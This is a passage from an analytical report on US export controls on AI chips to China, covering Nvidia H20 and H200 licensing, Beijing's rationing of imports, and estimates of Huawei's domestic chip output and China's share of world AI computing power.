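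Studies of the Entity List suggest the opposite. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 firms on the list with similar firms among about 28,000 Chinese companies that patent regularly. Being listed reduced the number of a firm's patents and their quality, measured by citations from later patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms that already had many patents were less affected.

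The two results are less contradictory than they look. The 2007 rule cut firms off from particular goods, while a listing can cut a firm off from most American technology and many of its American partners. Liu and colleagues also counted utility models, a lesser kind of patent that Cao and colleagues left out, but this can't fully explain the difference because the importers were granted more full invention patents as well. Liu and colleagues also had six years of results after the rule, whereas Cao and colleagues' data end in 2021 and most of the listings came after 2017. A firm that has lost its foreign partners may need longer than that to rebuild its research.

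In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) used the accounts of public and private companies from 2012 to 2024 to estimate the effects of listing. They estimated that it cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, without making firms noticeably more likely to fail. They could not tell whether listed firms had moved business to new affiliates, which would make the decline look worse than it was.

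Their result is also a reason for caution about several papers they review that find higher research intensity after listing. Research intensity is usually research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise even when spending falls. If a firm's research spending falls from 10 to 5 while its revenue falls from 100 to 42, its research intensity rises from 10% to about 12%.

These studies agree that the controls helped firms further up the Chinese supply chain. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the technologies that the sanctioned fields draw on. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, at Peking University, found that the controls led Chinese firms to buy from local suppliers, whose market and capacity for innovation grew. Reopening imports would threaten these suppliers.

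### When China was the one refusing

In 2010 China, which then dominated rare earth production, restricted its exports of the metals after a diplomatic dispute with Japan. Some rare earth prices rose by as much as 4,500%, according to NDTV. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) calculated how much rare earth each industry uses and sorted the relevant patents with a language model. Industries that relied heavily on rare earths increased their related innovation and their exports more than industries that did not.

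The proposed mechanism is that rare earths lack good substitutes, so a shortage makes it profitable to invent ways of using less. In a model that the researchers fitted to the data, the new technology made up for the welfare losses from the restrictions, but this result depends on the model's assumptions. The patent and export results are measurements, but they compare industries, so they do not show that the affected industries were better off than they would have been with cheap metals.

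India and the Soviet Union tried to make what they could not buy, while these manufacturers learned to use less of it, a response mostly missing from the case histories. An AI company can do the same by writing software that gets more out of each chip. Unlike a factory, these efficiency gains do not need protected orders to survive when imports resume, but they reduce how much the buyer benefits from those imports.

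### Gaps between the estimates and the choice

The studies of American controls measure what happens when sales stop. They can predict the effects of a reopening only if those effects run in reverse, so that if a denial raised research by half, renewed imports would remove the increase. The French departments are evidence against this, since the north did not return to its 1803 position. A direct test would compare products that a government removed from its control list with similar ones it kept on the list. CoCom's revisions must have produced many such products, but a researcher would need sales and production records for the buyers' own versions.

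A second gap is that difference-in-differences compares two groups of firms and does not measure the change for the whole country. If firms subject to a control hired engineers away from the comparison firms, the estimated effect would be the sum of one group's gain and the other's loss, even though the country had gained nothing. None of these studies estimates this displacement, and a forecast of China's computing power needs such an estimate.

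Patents are also a poor proxy for products. The importers in the 2007 study applied for many more patents while their sales fell. Firms also file patents for commercial reasons that have little to do with what they can make. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications in China fell by 12–40% in the restricted fields, relative to other fields, and that Chinese companies filed less abroad. Neither change necessarily means that companies were inventing less, because a company has little reason to patent an invention in a market where it no longer expects to sell.

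Cotton spinning was far easier to copy than chipmaking. An early jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages. One entrepreneur in Toulouse set up a mill for over 500 workers with 12 engineers from Britain, and in the first years of the war most of the new capacity came from firms entering the business for the first time. An advanced chip factory needs machines that only a few companies can make, and the controls on China cover many of those machines. In AEA's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász warned against using the French result to argue for protection now, because multinational firms can move technology and people around the world much more easily. Export controls are meant to prevent such transfers, as Britain's ban on selling spinning machines was, so the warning applies less to chips than to most goods. The blockade is reasonable evidence that an industry can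 keep skills it learned under protection, but weak evidence of how long a country would take to learn to make leading-edge chips.

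## China's response to reopened sales of Nvidia chips, 2025 to 2026

The studies of American controls could not measure what happens when sales resume, but events since 2025 provide some evidence. The United States blocked two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, and later agreed to let Chinese firms buy them. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and rationed the H200, while Chinese technology companies ordered far more Nvidia hardware than they could get.

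The evidence is much better on the American side. A Commerce Department official has testified to Congress, a House committee has published licence records, and Nvidia reports its sales to investors. Most figures on the Chinese side come from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. Two Chinese ministries did not reply when Reuters asked them about the import rules in November 2026.

### The H20, blocked and released

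In October 2022 the US government barred exports to China of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best AI accelerators. Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions that complied with the rules, but Washington barred those a year later. Nvidia then introduced the H20, which sold well until April 2025, when the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export it to China. The requirement was effectively a ban, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supply orders it could no longer use. In July the company announced that US officials had promised to grant licences.

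Washington reopened sales after only about three months, but Chinese officials did not welcome the move. On July 31 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied it. In August news organizations, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had not helped the American case in July when he said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. He was publicly describing a strategy of selling chips to weaken a rival's own program.

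Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. In the quarter that ended in October, after the reopening, it sold about $50 million, according to a summary of the company's earnings call by the software company VectorShift, which attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

In theory, those two reasons correspond to different outcomes. If officials kept willing customers away, the state chose persistence. If customers preferred Chinese chips, the domestic substitute had become good enough to hold its market. The H20 episode is not enough to distinguish them, because the chip was weak enough for both to be true. The H200 is a better test because it is useful for work that Chinese chips still do badly.

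### What Washington approved

President Trump's December 2025 permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China became a rule in January 2026, with a volume cap, laboratory tests and customer screening. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), witnesses at a House hearing that month did not think China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they all warned that wider access to American chips would help it. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China probably would overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell to it freely.

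In November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export-control law to publish the government's licence records, which are the best evidence of what the United States approved. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The records run from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X.

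AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department approved sales of 150,000 chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies accused of military ties, and together they account for 31% of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former US official, described this as the share of chips "sent to China", but the figure counts approved sales, and hardly any chips had arrived by May.

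The records mostly support earlier reports that about ten firms were approved for up to 100,000 chips each, since the total of 879,000 is not far below a million. But Tencent's 150,000 exceeds that limit. The limit may have applied to each supplier or each licence, or the reported limit may have been wrong.

Neither number is a good measure of what Chinese firms would have bought. An exporter that expects officials to cut its request has reason to ask for more than it needs, and several applications may cover the same demand. Still, the gap is probably too wide for inflated or duplicate requests to explain all of it. In the first half of 2026, Chinese firms probably wanted more chips than Washington would license, and Washington had licensed far more than Beijing was letting in.

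### Beijing's import approvals

Even after the United States licenses a chip for export, the buyer's government can block its import. Feng reported that Chinese officials deliberately held back purchases of the H200 in early 2026. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had earned nothing from the chip in China and did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports of it.

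The policy loosened in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) relays a report in The Information, based on two unidentified people, that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to state how many it needed and why and, according to Feng, explain why a Chinese chip would not do. Officials were still deciding on a total, which might be less than 200,000. One unnamed person separately told the South China Morning Post that Alibaba was among the firms due to receive approval.

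An allowance of 200,000 chips is small for a country with several large AI developers. A single data center can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which are a generation newer than the H200 and considerably faster.

Deliveries had begun by July 14, when Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that they were "trivial", as Quaggin reported. His statement is the firmest evidence about arrivals because he made it on the record. *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by late August, citing people described only as familiar with the matter. A Reuters report of November 6, carried by AsiaOne, cited one unnamed person as saying that "several" major internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

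About 10,000 chips is a tenth of what Washington was thought to allow each buyer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong and that the city cannot power them. Beijing probably set this condition, because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China and so give Washington little reason to keep the chips there. The power shortage is plausible, since an H200 can draw 700 watts and 600,000 of them would need 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of their servers.

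### Orders for a workstation card

Chinese firms also looked for Nvidia hardware that did not require an H200 licence. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards at about $11,400 each, for a total of more than $35 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is designed for powerful desktop workstations, and large AI companies would not normally build a data center around it, but it is among the strongest Nvidia chips that American rules still let Chinese firms buy.

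Nvidia's own production limited supply. The company told customers it could not promise to fill their orders. One unnamed person said it had warned partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had requested, which would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards for these three firms. Another unnamed person said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027, while orders from China alone had passed 6 million.

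The orders are evidence of strong demand, but they don't show that buyers planned to install 3 million cards. A buyer who expects to receive only a tenth of an order has reason to order ten times what it needs. Beijing also might not let the cards in. In September 2025, according to press reports from unnamed sources, the internet regulator told companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, an earlier workstation card that Nvidia had adapted for China.

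The table sets out what is known at each stage between a firm's wish to buy and a chip in its data center.

| Figure | Amount | Who controls it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips for which companies sought US licences, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | Suppliers and buyers | Official records, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| AI chips that Washington approved in that period | 879,000 | Commerce Department | The same records |
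| Chinese firms cleared to buy the H200 | About 10 | Commerce Department | Reuters report; the records confirm at least four |
| H200s that Beijing might admit in total | Under 200,000 | Chinese government | Two unnamed people, cited by The Information |
| H200s that each of several firms received | About 10,000 | Chinese government | One unnamed person, cited by Reuters |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Chinese government | Two unnamed people, cited by Reuters |
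| RTX PRO 5500 cards that three firms ordered | Over 3 million | Buyers | Two unnamed people, cited by Reuters |
| Share of those orders that Nvidia may fill | 5% to 10% | Nvidia | One unnamed person, cited by Reuters |

Prices also suggest demand for Nvidia chips. According to one unnamed person, the price of an H200 server tripled to more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for China. These prices reflect scarcity as well as demand, because both governments had made the chips scarce. Even so, they fit the theory section's prediction that users who are free to choose return to imports quickly.

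### Do the stock and the sales fit together?

The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong can be checked against Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Sales in the previous quarter were under 1% of its $89 billion data center revenue, or less than $890 million, according to Kress's remarks in August as 凤凰网 reported them. Nvidia made no such sales in the quarter before that. Its licensed H200 sales in China were therefore less than $3.3 billion by late October.

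If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have received less than $5,500 for each, and even less if the chips that reached the mainland are also counted. The weaker RTX PRO 5500 costs $11,400. Server prices also suggest a much higher price per chip. If an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan a year earlier, each chip and its share of the server cost about $35,000.

At $25,000 per chip, Nvidia's sales would cover at most about 130,000 chips. Even at an improbable $15,000, they would cover only about 220,000. If five to seven firms had received 10,000 chips each, those deliveries would total 50,000 to 70,000, leaving at most 80,000 for Hong Kong at the $25,000 price. The sales figure is therefore consistent with the reported deliveries but not with the reported stock.

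One possible explanation is that Nvidia had moved the chips without yet selling them. A company records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, so the $2.4 billion would not include warehoused chips that Nvidia still owned or deposits that buyers had paid. But 600,000 chips at $25,000 each are worth $15 billion, and the 25% duty on bringing them through the United States would have been $3.75 billion. Nvidia would have been taking a large risk on a government that had approved almost nothing.

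Late shipments are unlikely to explain the stock that Reuters reported on November 6, twelve days after the quarter closed. Chips delivered in between would count toward the next quarter, but on November 17 Kress said that the forecast for that quarter included no licensed Hopper products.

The stock may also be smaller than 600,000 chips. The two people who gave Reuters the number could have been counting chips that buyers had ordered or that Washington had licensed, whether or not they had reached Hong Kong. This explanation seems at least as likely as unsold inventory. Where Nvidia's sales figures conflict with the stock figure, the sales figures deserve more weight because the company is accountable for them, while nobody can question Reuters's sources. American customs records of the duty could settle the question if the government published them.

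In August Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center computing in China for the coming quarter, and then sold $2.4 billion there. Its November forecast made the same assumption, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The August assumption reflected caution about what Beijing would approve, and it proved wrong. The November one has a firmer basis because Nvidia had stopped shipping by then. It may not cover the RTX PRO 5500, since Nvidia designed that chip as a workstation product.

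### The halt and the rule on remote access

Nvidia stopped licensed Hopper shipments in the same week that Washington tightened its rules. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, told analysts that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia also set up a board committee on export controls. After Mast published the licence records, the company repeated that it had stopped shipping H200s "despite receiving some licenses". The licences therefore seem to have remained valid, and the decision to stop was Nvidia's, although political pressure surely influenced it. A supplier can end reopened sales without any new denial from its government, much as Boeing ended China's MD-90 program.

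Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also rent time on Nvidia chips in a data center abroad, for example in Malaysia, and use them over the internet. Because the chips never entered China, the company needed no import approval from Beijing. A new Commerce Department rule, which took effect on November 19, three days after the department filed it, requires a licence for such rentals above a certain size. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains the rule.

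Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose parent is based in one of them. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure behind the H100-equivalent. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers. The 10,000 chips that ByteDance reportedly received in China would be about 13 times the limit. The rule counts data centers that share work over a network together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among several sites.

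The rule also applies to chips already in place. A data center that was serving Chinese companies above the limit before November 19 has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the department's claims about past arrangements are open to legal challenge. The public can comment until January 19.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users. It narrows the ways a foreign factory can show that a chip it makes for a designer without American approval is not a restricted AI chip. Depending on where the designer is based, that could make it harder to have a home-designed chip manufactured abroad. Washington thus made it harder both to rent American chips and to replace them while its licences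 for the H200 were still formally in force.

According to Tao and Chi, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry objected the day after the filing that the American approach departed from the consensus between the two countries' leaders. In Washington, by contrast, lawmakers are scrutinizing the sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee held private interviews about Nvidia's H200 and H20 shipments between December 1 and 3, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia's Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, expects more questions in 2027, when the Democrats will control the House.

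### Why Beijing rationed the chips

Chinese officials restricted Nvidia chips that China's leading companies were eager to buy. Journalists and analysts have suggested several reasons, and how the rationing worked is better evidence for judging these reasons than officials' statements are.

The best-supported explanation is that China was protecting its domestic chip industry. The Straits Times reported that the delays came partly from a fear in Beijing that a flood of American processors would hold back the industry. The rules fit this explanation well, since Chinese officials reportedly admitted imports only where domestic producers had least to offer and asked each buyer why a local chip would not do. The easing in July also came when demand for computing exceeded supply. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, told Feng that Beijing might admit the H200 because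 domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

Chinese chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill, so protecting them from Nvidia makes more sense as a policy about software. Programmers will keep writing for Nvidia's software unless a lack of its chips forces them to learn Huawei's. In September 2026 Huawei opened the development of CANN, its software platform for AI chips, to outside programmers. Xiang Ligang, a telecom analyst in Beijing, told Tao and Chi that as more developers adapt their programs to Chinese hardware, Nvidia would face harder competition in China even if Washington relaxed its controls. If that is Beijing's reasoning, being denied Nvidia chips has given China a chance to end its dependence on the company, and unlimited H200 imports would waste that chance.

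Security probably explains China's rules for government users of Nvidia chips better than it explains a national limit, though it is the reason Beijing has stated most openly. In 2025 Beijing said the H20 might contain backdoors, and it has since cited cybersecurity over the H200. The fear has some basis, since American lawmakers have proposed putting location tracking in exported chips, and every H200 bound for China has to pass through the United States for testing. But officials worried about spying or sabotage would bar the chips from ministries, banks and telephone networks and let a video company use them for almost anything. Beijing instead approved them first for training DeepSeek's and Alibaba's best models, which are some of the most valuable things an intruder could steal.

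Beijing may also have been bargaining. Trump agreed to H200 sales after a summit with President Xi Jinping, so chips were already part of a wider negotiation, and Beijing could hope that refusing a chip two generations old would get it a newer one. It had used trade as leverage in 2025, when it withheld rare earths and Washington restored licences for jet engines. Refusing to buy chips is a much weaker threat than withholding exports. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from Hopper chips in China was about 2% of its reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion that quarter. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that the whole Chinese market would be worth about $50 billion a year. Even so, most of the immediate harm from refusal falls on Chinese firms that lack computing power. Bargaining could explain when Beijing eased its limits, but no published evidence connects any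 particular approval to a concession.

Distrust of American supply seems the most natural explanation for China's rationing of Nvidia chips, though distrust would not by itself lead to rationing. Washington has given China plenty of cause for distrust. In twenty months it blocked the H20, released it, demanded a share of the revenue, licensed the H200 with conditions and then restricted chips abroad. But a buyer who expects a supplier to stop selling soon should buy as much as possible while it can, and American officials have limited aircraft parts because they expect China to do that. Installed chips keep working after sales are blocked again, at least until they break or need software that Nvidia has stopped providing.

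Distrust and protection together would explain the policy. If Beijing expects to lose access again, it needs domestic chips and programmers who can use them, and large imports would slow the growth of both. Officials might then accept a shortage now to get a stronger substitute later. This is the best reading of the evidence, but it is inferred from the terms of the rationing, and a single published planning document could overturn it.

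In the terms used for the historical cases, China in 2026 is on the border between persistence and a dual track. Licensed imports were so small that a strict classification would be persistence. But officials planned to admit more for a particular use and chose the recipients, as governments on a dual track usually do. Nvidia stopped shipping before it was clear how large the quota would become.

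### Imports for training, domestic chips for inference

The evidence for a plan to reserve imported H200s for training and favor Chinese processors for inference is a report in The Information citing two unnamed sources, though the plan is consistent with what Chinese commentators recommend.

Training depends more than inference on reliable hardware and well-tested software. A large training run splits one calculation across thousands of accelerators that must constantly exchange results, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others. Engineers also keep changing the program as they try new ideas, and they rely on tools that Nvidia and its users have built over many years. Inference is easier to divide. Each request can go to a small group of chips, so a fault spoils only a few answers. Engineers can also adapt a finished model to a Chinese chip once and then run it many millions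 of times.

Xiang told Tao and Chi that training the largest models still needs advanced hardware but that "many inference tasks don't need high-end chips at all". As an example, Xiang described a robot that uses a small model for movement and a larger one only for harder tasks. In June 2026 Huawei and the Hubei branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, said that an inference system with Huawei's Ascend chips had handled long inputs, such as extended conversations and computer code, in a test on a live telecom network. Because the companies announced the result themselves and Global Times repeated it to make a case for domestic chips, it is modest evidence that the chips can do this work, and it doesn't show that they do so cheaply.

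The division also has an economic purpose, since it would keep inference programmers together on domestic platforms. Popular AI services answer requests all day, so inference could bring domestic producers large, steady orders.

The plan's weakness is high-bandwidth memory, which matters most for inference and which Chinese firms struggle to make. Beijing is reserving inference for domestic producers even though their main shortage, memory, hurts them there, partly because their other shortcomings would hurt even more in training. India made a similar split, but between separate organizations (forecasters and universities), whereas ByteDance and Alibaba both train models and serve them to customers.

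The split between training and inference is difficult to enforce because the same H200 can do both, and the two jobs overlap in practice. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt large numbers of problems and then adjusting it according to the results, and producing those attempts is inference. A company that obtains 10,000 H200s for training could use them to answer customers' requests between training runs, and officials would have to monitor its data centers to find out.

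## Estimating China's AI computing power under each choice

Licensed H200s are one of several ways for Chinese firms to gain computing power. A forecast has to add the sources together without counting any of them twice, and a short formula helps:

C = D + (1 − s)aM + R

C is the computing power that Chinese firms gain in a year. D is what Chinese chipmakers would produce if no finished chips came in, and M is the quantity of imports on offer. Beijing admits a share a of those imports, and s is displacement, the domestic output lost for each unit imported. R covers smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. C, D, M and R are in H100-equivalents, while a and s are fractions.

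Return, dual track and persistence differ mainly in a, which falls from nearly 1 under return to nearly 0 under persistence. The American argument over chip sales is mostly about s. A forecaster needs D before either of those matters, and estimates of D for 2026 range from about 210,000 to 1.3 million.

### Domestic output in 2026

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Its analysts started with high-bandwidth memory because Huawei has had more trouble getting it than processors. They listed every source of this memory available to Huawei and worked out which Ascend model could use each one and how many chips it would support.

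| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
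| Total | | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Chips with foreign high-bandwidth memory make up about 43% of that computing power, and chips with Chinese memory only 14%. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips in 2026. Its analysts inferred the quantity of smuggled memory from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, and they call the estimate highly speculative.

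McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, takes a simpler approach and assumes Huawei's output rather than modeling it. In the median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026, half of them 910Cs and half 950s. The high case doubles that. At the per-chip rates in the table, the two cases come to about 650,000 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

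The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has warned against large H200 sales, gives lower estimates. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, a newer Nvidia chip worth about 3.4 H100s, or 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents. In its comments on the January 2026 export rule, the Institute for Progress said a million H200-class chips would be about four times what all of China could make that year, which implies Chinese production of about 250,000 such chips.

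| Estimate for 2026 | Covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, on the January rule | All Chinese makers | About 250,000 |
| The same think tank, cited by the Hudson Institute | Huawei | 210,000 to 550,000 |
| McGuire, median case | Huawei | 650,000 |
| Epoch AI | Huawei | 880,000 |
| McGuire, high case | Huawei | 1.3 million |

One Huawei chip, the 950PR, may account for most of the gap between the think tank's estimate and Epoch AI's. The 950PR doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei intends it for the stage of inference in which the chip reads the user's input, which needs less of that memory. An analyst who assumed that every Ascend chip needs this scarce memory would have missed this chip. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's larger estimate falls to 500,000, which is within the think tank's range.

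The higher estimates look more accurate so far. McGuire's high case assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. The US Commerce Department's estimate was 200,000. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000. The Decoder reported a projection of 805,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis, but the two figures are not fully independent because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis. Huawei's production relied partly on a stock of 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) that TSMC had made in Taiwan despite the controls, and Huawei can't easily get more this way.

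Huawei's revenue forecast suggests that it may be making fewer than 1.5 million AI chips this year. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, or $8,000 a chip if it sells 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, the 950DTs alone would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips, which seems too low. Alternatively, Huawei may be charging less than outsiders think, or keeping many chips for its own cloud business, where they earn no sales revenue.

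Epoch AI's analysts estimate that Huawei produces about 80% of China's AI computing output, so 880,000 for Huawei implies roughly 1.1 million for the country. That leaves 220,000 for all other producers, including Cambricon, which is aiming for half a million chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The calculations below use 1.1 million for D and then check how the results change if the true figure is 250,000. D includes chips that contain smuggled memory, so including that memory in R would count it twice.

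### Why memory is the limit

Chipmakers print many dies on a wafer, a disc of silicon, and cut them apart. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Under its baseline forecast, Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

Yield, the share of dies that work, could change these estimates. Defects are spread roughly evenly over a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone dies work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would. The same calculation gives about 18% for dies the size of those in the 910C and 35% for the smaller ones in the 950, which is a good reason for Huawei to have shrunk them.

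Even a 35% yield would be enough to make the 950s in the table, which need 2.1 million good dies. A wafer holds about 140 dies of that size, of which about 50 would work, so Huawei would use 43,000 wafers in the year. That is 3,600 a month, or 6% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026. Real yields are secret, and phone chips and Cambricon's accelerators compete for the same production lines, but yields would have to be several times lower before wafers limited the number of 950s.

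Memory is a much tighter constraint. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, to devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory in 2026, six times as many as in late 2025, then 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treated these as year-end rates and allowed five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese memory by three quarters. Both seem reasonable, but a modest error in either would change the estimate a lot.

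Chinese output could stall in 2027 because the stockpile used for most of the 910Cs will be gone and Chinese high-bandwidth memory will still be scaling up. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many memory wafers as at the end of 2026, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million.

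Huawei sounds more confident. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters while admitting that it can't meet demand. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) puts the launch of that chip, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027. An earlier launch doesn't increase the memory supply, though, so the number of 960DTs Huawei produces will matter more than the launch date.

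### China's share of the world's AI computing power

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of the new supply in the first half of 2026. China had about 10% of the computing power but 18% of the chips (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, since nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor to memory. Ascend chips assembled in China need a separate estimate.

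The world total comes from a different count, Epoch AI's July data on just over 60 very large sites, three of them Chinese, as reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). All the sites together have about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed AI computing power. This implies a world total of about 44 million, of which China's 10% is about 4.4 million. So 600,000 H200s would add about 14% to what Chinese firms already have.

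Satellite images provide a check that doesn't depend on customs forms or company statements. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centers in China. They found that it has enough power for up to 286 megawatts of AI equipment and estimated its computing power at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. This is consistent with a chip shortage in China, although Chinese firms could also be spreading their chips over many smaller sites.

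Speakers from China often quote larger shares. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share of global computing capacity at 21% and the United States' at 46%. Wu was referring to computing capacity in general, so a forecaster who takes the 21% as a share of AI chips will overstate China's share by a factor of two.

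### The formula with 600,000 H200s

Press reports say that about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong. Nvidia's accounts make that figure hard to believe, but it is convenient to use as the size of an offer. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent by peak speed, so M is 600,000.

| Case | a | s | Calculation | Imports add | D + imports, if D is 1.1 million | D + imports, if D is 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
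| Full admission, nothing displaced | 1 | 0 | 600,000 × 1 × 1 | 600,000 | 1.7 million | 850,000 |
| Half admitted, some displacement | 0.5 | 0.3 | 600,000 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 210,000 | 1.31 million | 460,000 |
| Almost nothing admitted | 0.08 | 0 | 600,000 × 0.08 × 1 | 48,000 | 1.15 million | 298,000 |

The last row is close to what happened in 2026, if five to seven firms received about 10,000 chips each. With the higher value of D, full admission would have raised China's legal supply by 55%, while the actual policy raised it by about 4%. With the lower value, full admission would have more than tripled it. Beijing's rationing therefore looks like a modest sacrifice or a reckless one depending largely on how much computing power a forecaster thinks Chinese firms produce.

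Peak speed overstates the performance of the Chinese chips. According to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek concluded that a 910C does about 60% of the work of an H100, though its peak speed is 79% of the H100's. If all Chinese chips fell short by the same proportion, D would drop from 1.1 million to about 840,000. Peak speed understates the H200's performance on much inference, because its memory is about 43% faster than the H100's. For that work, 600,000 H200s would match more than 800,000 H100s.

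### Smuggled and rented chips

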